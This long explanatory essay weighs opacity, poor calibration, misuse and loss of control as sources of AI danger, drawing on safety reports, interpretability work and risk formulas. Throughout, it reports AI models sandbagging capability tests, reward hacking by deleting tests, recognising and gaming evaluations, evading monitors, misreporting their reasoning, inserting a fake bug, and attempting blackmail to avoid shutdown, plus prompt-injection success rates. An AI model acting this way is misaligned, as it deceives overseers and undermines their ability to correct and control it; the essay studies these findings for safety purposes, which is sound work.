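# Unpredictable Behaviour or Capability: Where the Danger from Advanced AI Comes From

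## The question and the terms it turns on

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from drafting a letter to writing software. An AI agent is a general-purpose system that can also take actions, such as opening files and using websites, and carry a job through many steps with little or no human oversight. People who consider the most advanced of these systems dangerous disagree about why, and their answers fall roughly into three groups.

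Some people think the danger from advanced AI comes from unexpected behaviour. Developers train a modern AI system on data instead of writing out the rules it follows, and afterwards they often cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another, or foresee where it will go wrong. People who hold this view expect a disaster to look like a mistake. Courts have already seen a small version of this in legal briefs that cite precedents a chatbot made up and presented as fact.

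Others fear loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. This danger comes from competence, because an agent that can plan over long periods, copy itself to other machines and hide what it is doing may not be as easy to stop as one that loses track of its task halfway through.

The remaining answer is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's network or to get help with a biological weapon. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the system may then be working exactly as its designers intended.

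One person can hold more than one of these views. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, came close to stating all three in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding, and that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The dispute is therefore mostly about how much weight to give each view. This matters because money and attention are limited, and a precaution that works well against mistakes may do little against a criminal.

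### The vocabulary

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task and it tries. Propensity is what the system tends to do when left to choose. For example, if an agent can find security flaws in a bank's software, it has that capability whether or not anyone ever asks it to look for them. If the agent comes across such a flaw while doing another job, its propensity is its tendency to report the flaw, ignore it or use it to break in.

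It can be hard to tell capability from propensity in testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on the models' use. A low score can therefore mean either that a system cannot do something or that it can but did not.

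Opacity means that nobody, including the developer, can explain from a system's internals why it produced an output. Suppose a model approves one loan application and rejects another that is nearly the same. The developer can read every number inside the model and still not know why the two decisions differed.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. An AI system that claims to be 95% sure of its answers but gets only 60% of them right is badly calibrated because it is overconfident. Calibration is separate from knowledge. A program that answers "50%" whenever someone asks whether a fair coin will land heads is perfectly calibrated, but its answer doesn't help anyone predict the toss.

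Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, as distinct from its average success. Suppose two bookkeeping programs each get 80 invoices in 100 right. One handles every domestic invoice correctly and fails on the foreign ones, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any invoice. An office using the first program can give the foreign invoices to a person, but if it uses the second, somebody has to check everything. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, so their "reliability challenges" include invented facts, faulty code and bad medical advice as well as inconsistency.

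Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests might learn to delete the tests it fails. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Saying that a machine has aims need not imply that it has a mind. Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Aims can be defined similarly: a system has an aim if its behaviour keeps tending towards some result when the circumstances change.

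Harm that neither the user nor the system was aiming at is an accident. The made-up legal precedent is an accident on any ordinary reading, but the deleted tests are not. Other cases are harder to classify. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Bengio and colleagues count this as misalignment, since nobody intended such messages, but say it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. It is hard to tell from one conversation whether the chatbot was aiming at anything, even in the thin sense.

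### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

The word "unpredictable" covers two different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to the other.

A system can vary from run to run. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Such a system may still be very well understood. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down next year but knows fairly accurately how many will. Similarly, a developer who has run the same task ten thousand times cannot predict the result of a single run but knows how often the system fails and can plan around it.

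A system can also surprise its developer even when its behaviour does not vary. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they tested it in game levels where they had moved the coin, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location because doing so had always been the same as fetching the coin during training. This is a simple example of misalignment, and the behaviour is easy to predict once someone has seen it.

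The two kinds of error call for different remedies. Running a task five times and taking the majority answer removes many of the errors that vary between runs. Repetition doesn't help with the coin agent, because all five copies will walk to the same empty spot and their agreement will look like confirmation. The fault shows up only under new conditions, so somebody has to think of testing the agent with the coin somewhere else. Statisticians call the part of an error that changes between runs variance and the part that repeats bias.

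An AI model can surprise its developers with a skill as well as a fault. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear in training without anyone expecting them, and that even someone who knew every detail of how the developer trained the model would struggle to foresee. If a developer discovers after release that its model can break into computer networks, people who fear the unexpected and people who fear capability can both reasonably cite the discovery as evidence for their view.

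### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers crime and harmful AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, and the report covers two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Systemic risks are largely outside this dispute because they don't require any single harmful act by a machine or a criminal.

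The middle category surprisingly puts unreliability and loss of control under one heading, because Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. That definition covers both a chatbot that invents a legal precedent and an agent that resists being switched off, since no person wanted either result.

In other respects they are nearly opposites. A reliability failure usually happens because a system is not good enough at its task, whereas loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, requires a very capable system. They name three conditions for loss of control: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides the access and opportunity. Progress in AI can therefore improve one kind of malfunction while worsening the other, and it seems to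 have done so. They report that between January 2025 and the new edition, systems generally became more reliable and invented facts less often, but models also showed more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight. To give a useful answer about whether "malfunctions" are getting better or worse, we have to assess the two kinds separately.

Different bodies also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged, based on research published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The UN panel set a lower threshold in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel uses the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous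 system. Bengio, who chairs the first project and co-chairs the panel, said then that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system that summer. The two judgements differ partly because of events and partly because of the definitions, so a claim that control "has been lost" needs a note of which definition the speaker is using.

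Grey and Segerie sort risks differently, dividing them by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, with no category for ordinary unreliability. They treat accidents and unpredictability, along with competitive pressure between developers, as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe. They also warn that many documented risks fit no single category. On this scheme, the first camp has identified a real problem but misclassified it, because unexpected behaviour would be less a danger of its own than something that amplifies the other dangers.

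### A simple model of expected harm

Whether that is right depends on how the factors that produce harm combine. Safety engineers commonly define risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI, taking it from an international safety standard and from the work of the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Kaplan and Garrick added that one must also specify the scenario, meaning what exactly would happen. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, which is the average loss over many repetitions.

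For AI the sum needs two terms, since some harm is intended by a person and some is not:

H = (N × p × s) + (A × q × d)

The first term is unintended harm. N is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, p is the chance that a task leads to a harmful act, and s is the average severity of such an act. This term covers accidents and most loss of control, because no person wanted the outcome, even if the system was in some sense aiming at it. The second term is deliberate harm. A is the number of attempts people make to do damage with AI, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average severity of a success. This term includes cases where somebody instructs a system to escape human control, which Bengio and colleagues consider possible in principle.

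As an invented example, suppose an office assistant makes a harmful error once in 1,000 tasks, and each error costs 10,000 dollars. Its expected cost is 10 dollars a task. A more advanced system, which a bank trusts with its payments, errs only once in 100,000 tasks, but each error costs 100 million dollars, so its expected cost is 1,000 dollars a task. That is 100 times higher even though errors are 100 times rarer, because each error costs 10,000 times as much. To match the office assistant's expected cost, the bank's system would have to err no more than once in 10 million tasks.

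Deliberate harm works the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals make 2,000 attempts in a year, 1% succeed, and each success does 5 million dollars of damage. The expected harm is 100 million dollars. If a more capable system raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples, even though the system has made no error.

Within each term the factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the term. No single factor can therefore be "the source" of the harm, just as the length of a field can't be the source of its area. Asking which factor is the source makes sense only if it means asking which factor, if changed, would lower the harm most. The answer depends on which of the two terms is larger and on how far each factor can be changed in practice. A developer might be able to cut p by nine-tenths with better training but have almost no influence over A, or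 the reverse.

On this reading, the three answers depend on judgements about different terms. People who worry about opaque systems focus on p, which they think nobody can measure or reduce with confidence. Those who expect loss of control think that s has no natural upper limit, and that p may jump once a system can get around its overseers. People who worry about misuse focus on A, q and d.

Capability affects nearly all of these variables rather than having one of its own. Better systems may make fewer ordinary mistakes, which lowers p, but people give them more tasks and more important ones, which raises N and s, and they are more useful to criminals, which raises q. Touzet and colleagues similarly insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. Someone who says that capability is the danger is therefore making a claim about the net effect of all these changes,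 which could be true for one system and false for another.

The model is incomplete. Its factors are not independent, especially in the second term: criminals choose their targets, and they will try more often if they hear that attempts succeed. An average also doesn't show how losses are spread. If every copy of a system has the same fault, as the coin agent's copies would, the expected harm may be no higher than with scattered errors, but all of it can happen on the same day. A thousand small losses are also not equivalent to one that nobody recovers from, even if multiplying the factors gives the same result. Grey and Segerie note that after an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, there would be no chance to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

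The hardest problem is estimating p. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system errs less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 test tasks without a failure, and for once in ten million, about 30 million. The test tasks must also resemble the ones the system will meet in use, and that condition failed when the researchers moved the coin. Engineers can avoid some of this testing for a bridge because they can calculate from its design what load it will bear, but nobody has a design of that kind for a current AI system.

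## The case that the danger lies in opacity

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the lack of such a design is behind much of what worries people about AI. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work inside. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a commercial interest in it because some customers will pay for decisions that a company can explain, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

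### Amodei's argument

The argument begins with the fact that developers do not write out a model's rules. They choose only an overall structure, the kind of data and a learning procedure, and training then sets the billions of numbers that together determine what the model does. Amodei compares this to growing a plant. A gardener can put up a trellis and decide roughly where the plant goes, but cannot foresee its exact shape.

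Amodei argues that AI systems are opaque because nobody designed the mechanisms behind their behaviour. If people cannot explain a system's behaviour, he reasons, they cannot predict it well either, and so cannot rule out that it will do something harmful.

Amodei applies this first to misalignment. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people, and a developer who can only observe its behaviour would struggle to detect this because a deceptive model can appear well behaved. He likens the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that the danger is real, which he thinks is one reason some people find the theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable.

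People can misuse a model through jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers can find a jailbreak only by trying it, so they never know how many remain. Amodei suggests that if developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model holds. Opacity also keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, because nobody can put a limit on its rare mistakes and because the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions. Keeping AI out of such work is more a lost benefit than a danger.

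Few people dispute that developers grow models in this sense. The step from explanation to prediction is weaker, since people often predict things they cannot explain. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. But the tables worked because the moon and the coastline stayed much the same, whereas AI systems are continually used in new conditions.

The step from "nobody can rule out harm" to "this is dangerous" needs a further premise about what the system can do. A model that sorts holiday photos may be as opaque as one that manages a company's servers, but nobody worries about it. Amodei supplies this premise when he calls it unacceptable to be ignorant about systems that will be central to the economy and national security and will act with great autonomy. In the formula for expected harm, p is the chance that a task leads to a harmful act. Opacity stops people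 from learning what p is and makes it harder for them to reduce it, but does not by itself raise it.

### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

Amodei and other Anthropic researchers had described part of this problem three years earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The formulas fit so well that a developer can use them to estimate a model's overall performance before training it, but not to predict which particular things the model will be able to do.

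Ganguli and colleagues give the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day.

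Some of the jump may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 20% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). At 43% per digit it gets 8% of the answers right, and at 93% it gets 80%. A developer who had tracked single digits might therefore have predicted the jump, but only by knowing beforehand that addition was the skill to watch. That is much harder to know about a skill nobody has thought of than about one as obvious as addition.

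Ganguli and colleagues also describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so a product with one purpose gave access to nearly everything the underlying model could do. Developers may therefore release a model without knowing most of its abilities, since some are discovered only when a user happens to ask for them. The model is unpredictable here in the sense that it surprises its developers.

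### Whether safety requires prediction

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a philosophical version of the case in a forum essay, *Pessimism about AI Safety*. They take making an AI system safe to mean ensuring that its actions lead to outcomes within some acceptable set, which might be as broad as "humanity survives" or as narrow as "the system does not lie to its operators". Anyone who claims that a system is aligned is therefore predicting what kinds of outcome it will work towards. They conclude that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them.

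One might reply that knowing a system's goals is enough. People watching AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, could not predict its next move, but they could tell that the move would help it win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict every move, but they ask how anyone would know the goal. If a goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, knowing the goal requires predicting the system's behaviour. If the system acquired the goal in training, it may not be the one the developers wanted. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze and then, once it has access to paint, covers the ground in red. Engineers would know a goal they had written directly into the system, but nobody knows how to build advanced AI that way.

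The argument is persuasive so far, and the agent that ignored the moved coin is a real example. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that predicting a highly intelligent system may be impossible. They say no thinker can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before going through it. A usable method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system. But then the system could run the method on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts their first premise.

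The argument's weak point is the phrase "for certain". Most people can say that they will not attack a neighbour tomorrow, and they are nearly always right, even though they have not weighed every reason that might come up. Engineers similarly need a low enough probability of harm rather than certainty. The argument also conflicts with Amodei's hopes, because if it were sound, looking inside a very intelligent model would not give anyone a practical way to predict it. For Amodei, unpredictability comes from ignorance that research can reduce, whereas in this argument it comes from intelligence, which is closer to the view of people who fear capability.

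### Why testing cannot replace understanding

A developer who cannot explain a model can still test it, and the figure of 300,000 test tasks for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 shows how far that goes. It comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each task and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

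(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is nearly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which is where the 300,000 comes from. If one test fails, the developer needs about 474,000 tests, with no second failure, to claim the same bound. A system that meets this bound and handles a million tasks a day could still fail ten times a day.

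Safety audits are much smaller than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, describes about 3,200 sessions in which another AI model probed its behaviour in simulated scenarios. If a particular fault never appeared in 3,200 independent sessions, the bound on its rate would be about 1 in 1,070. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would escape such an audit 73% of the time. Faults this rare matter to Anthropic. When its own staff used the model, monitoring caught it trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses.

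The comparison is rough because a session is longer than a response. Many of the scenarios also give the model opportunities to misbehave, so the audit should catch more misbehaviour than a random sample of ordinary work would. But Anthropic ran each of about 1,600 scenarios twice, so the sessions were not fully independent.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that will make a model fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, withstood 99.79% of such attacks in one automated test, a large improvement on its predecessor's 96.23%. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

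Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with deterministic guarantees, which are assurances that a system meets precise safety criteria in specified situations. Opacity makes strong guarantees like these very hard to give for current AI models, so developers have to rely on testing even for the most severe risks.

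### Models that recognise tests

The bound of 3/n holds only if the test tasks resemble real use. If a model can tell the two apart and behaves better in tests, even a million clean results describe only its behaviour in tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI.

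Developers estimate this awareness partly by counting how often a model remarks in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, that it may be in a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. In July it found a lower rate for Opus 5 than for the comparison models, and said it was unclear why. A lower rate could mean that a model suspects tests less often, or only that it writes down its suspicions less often.

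Researchers can also look in a model's internals for signs that it thinks it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports such signs in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of the individual turns in the conversations, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness and 9.4% showed an ambiguous one. In 6.5%, the internals suggested awareness but the text did not mention it, and in 1.1% the text did mention it. Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

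The internal measure also missed cases, as the researchers found no clear internal sign of test awareness in most of the turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic still considered the overall rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to say that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of test awareness and of reasoning about grading, but found only modest effects on behaviour.

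The chain of thought may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control what it wrote there better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

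A model could also pass a test without realising it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says its methods might miss a model that sabotages work only when confident of success.

### What interpretability can show in 2026

Asking a model to explain itself does not solve the problem. In one case Anthropic found while reviewing the training of Opus 5, the model was answering a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar, but it told the user that only one option kept the diagonals correctly aligned, as if it had checked them all.

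Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal deception and other faults without relying on the model's answers. He recommends keeping the scan out of training, because a developer who trains a model to produce good readings can no longer trust them. In 2025 such a scan was still far off. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion or more. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

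In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the model's internal state would alter what it was likely to say then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to the model's state at a single moment produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. Many of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

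The researchers tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario. The model acted as an assistant with access to a company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

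This result gives a measure of how weak testing can be. By the 3/n formula, no failures in 180 independent runs would put the failure rate below 1.7%, but the rate after the intervention was more than four times as high. The comparison calls for caution because the 180 runs came from only six prompts, and a model with some of its internal patterns removed is not the same as a model in real use. In the large majority of the altered runs, the model still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

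The lens can also reveal faults on ordinary tasks. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked it for a routine program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. No such words appeared for a version without that training. The researchers already knew of the fault, however, and searched for words connected with deception. A more natural case came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. After failing to find a bug in a piece of software, the model turned to inserting a made-up one, and "panic" appeared in the lens just as it changed course.

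The technique also works on at least one model other than Claude. In *J-Space*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reproduced a small example on one of them. But the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. According to Anthropic, the patterns it detects also play no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all harmful planning involves these patterns, and they think that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not. A developer who sees "fraud" in the readings has good reason to investigate, but finding nothing does not establish that the model is safe.

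### Objections from everyday trust and from misuse

One objection is that people already rely on many things they cannot explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Patients trust surgeons with their lives, although nobody can read a surgeon's thoughts from a brain scan. By this reasoning, if opacity were so dangerous, nobody should take medicines or hire people.

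One reply is that we have good reasons to trust drugs and people without fully understanding how they work. A pill works the same way inside a clinical trial as outside it, so the trial provides some evidence about later patients. Even so, a trial of 3,000 people with no case of a side effect cannot rule out one that affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Employers have a lifetime's experience of human behaviour, and a dishonest surgeon works in only one hospital at a time, whereas one AI model can run as thousands of copies with the same fault.

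Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more sympathetic to the objection. They argue that people with good judgement and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. In one of their examples, an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard checks the video and sees no weapon, the error goes no further. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, it may open fire before anyone can stop it. The objection is therefore good where a competent person checks the system's advice, but much weaker where the system acts alone.

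Misuse is a separate difficulty, because a fully understood system would still obey an owner who wanted to do harm. The reply is that better understanding could protect against other users, since a developer could find jailbreaks and remove dangerous knowledge before release. But Amodei limits his claim about misuse to models that people reach through a developer's servers. He notes that when anyone can download a model, users can strip out the safeguards. Interpretability also doesn't restrain the owner, who can use it to strengthen an ability as well as to weaken one. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a Claude model's internal pattern for a single concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

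## The case that the danger lies in poor calibration and unreliability

People can use an opaque system fairly safely if it warns them when it is likely to be wrong. A radiologist does not need to know how a program reads X-rays if the readings it reports with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time, because she can spend her time on the less confident ones. On this view, the danger begins when the warnings fail. The system is right often enough that people give it important work, but it sounds just as confident when it is wrong, so nobody checks its answer.

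Suppose a clinic uses a program to answer questions about drug doses. A pharmacist can check an answer for 5 dollars, and an error that nobody catches costs 100 dollars on average, so the clinic should check any answer that has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the program reports 98% confidence in an answer, the clinic will skip the check. If only 80% of those answers are right, each one costs the clinic 20 dollars on average, four times the price of a check. The clinic would be better off with a less accurate program whose stated confidence matched how often it was right.

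Many errors do harm only if nobody catches them first, so overconfidence can raise p, the chance that a task leads to a harmful act, even when the system makes no more errors than before. Any resulting disaster would be an accident that required neither a hostile aim nor superhuman ability.

### Marcus's distinction and Perrow's theory

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, gave an early statement of this view in his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Marcus argued that people were confusing the two risks, and that systems far short of AGI could already do serious harm. He worried about mediocre AI that, despite being unreliable, had a huge number of users and growing access to the outside world.

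AI systems have improved so much since then that the best are no longer "mediocre." But the argument doesn't depend on that description, because the harm comes from the gap between how much people trust a system and how much they should. That gap can grow even as the system improves, if trust grows faster.

An older theory of industrial accidents explains why small errors might have large effects. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves no time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others.

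Perrow's central case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When an indicator light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. In effect, the light gave a wrong reading with no sign of uncertainty, and the operators relied on it when they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted.

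A company that lets AI agents read its email, update its records and pay its invoices becomes more tightly coupled, because each agent acts within seconds and its output becomes another program's input. If Perrow was right, better agents would make accidents rarer but would not rule them out, and delaying each payment by a day might help more. Other sociologists have replied that some complex and fast-moving organisations, such as air traffic control, have excellent safety records. But their safety depends on staff who report small errors and admit when they are unsure.

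### Measuring calibration

Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a system's answers into bands by stated confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then they average the gaps, giving each band a weight according to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

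N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in band b. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right, the gap is 20 percentage points. Because all the answers fall in one band, the ECE is also 20 points. If the system then gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the second gap is zero and the ECE falls to 10 points, even though its answers at 90% confidence are as misleading as before.

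Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. A system that reports 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same 20-point gap as one that is overconfident by 20 points, but the underconfident system mostly wastes people's time on needless checks.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the system can pick out its own errors. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and reports 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the 30 wrong answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. A result of 50% is no better than chance. Someone deciding which answers to check needs good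 discrimination as well as good calibration.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Some facts, such as the spelling of common words, follow patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays do not. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such patternless facts will be at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training data.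 If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to make the model more useful and more truthful. It could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

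Two hypothetical models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76 points to the first model's 70. A developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to release the second model, although its users will get 24 false statements.

To change this, the researchers propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

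c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero, the score for "I don't know", only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points. For a model that is 60% confident, answering has an expected score of −0.6 (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it does better to say "I don't know". In the example above, the cautious model would still score 70, but the guesser would fall from 76 to 4.

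This explanation makes overconfidence seem less mysterious than the argument from opacity might suggest. Developers can see why training would produce false birthdays in general, even though they cannot trace a particular one through the model's internals. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything else, though few people would want to use it.

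Their paper is an argument about incentives, however, and includes no experiment showing that changing the scores fixes a model. The proposal also requires good discrimination. If a model reports 70% confidence for every answer, a threshold of 75% makes it refuse every question, and a threshold of 65% makes it answer every question, including those it gets wrong.

### Calibration results from 2026

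In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton University, tested whether current models' confidence is good enough for this kind of use. They studied 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the best available.

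The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. After an agent finished each task, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

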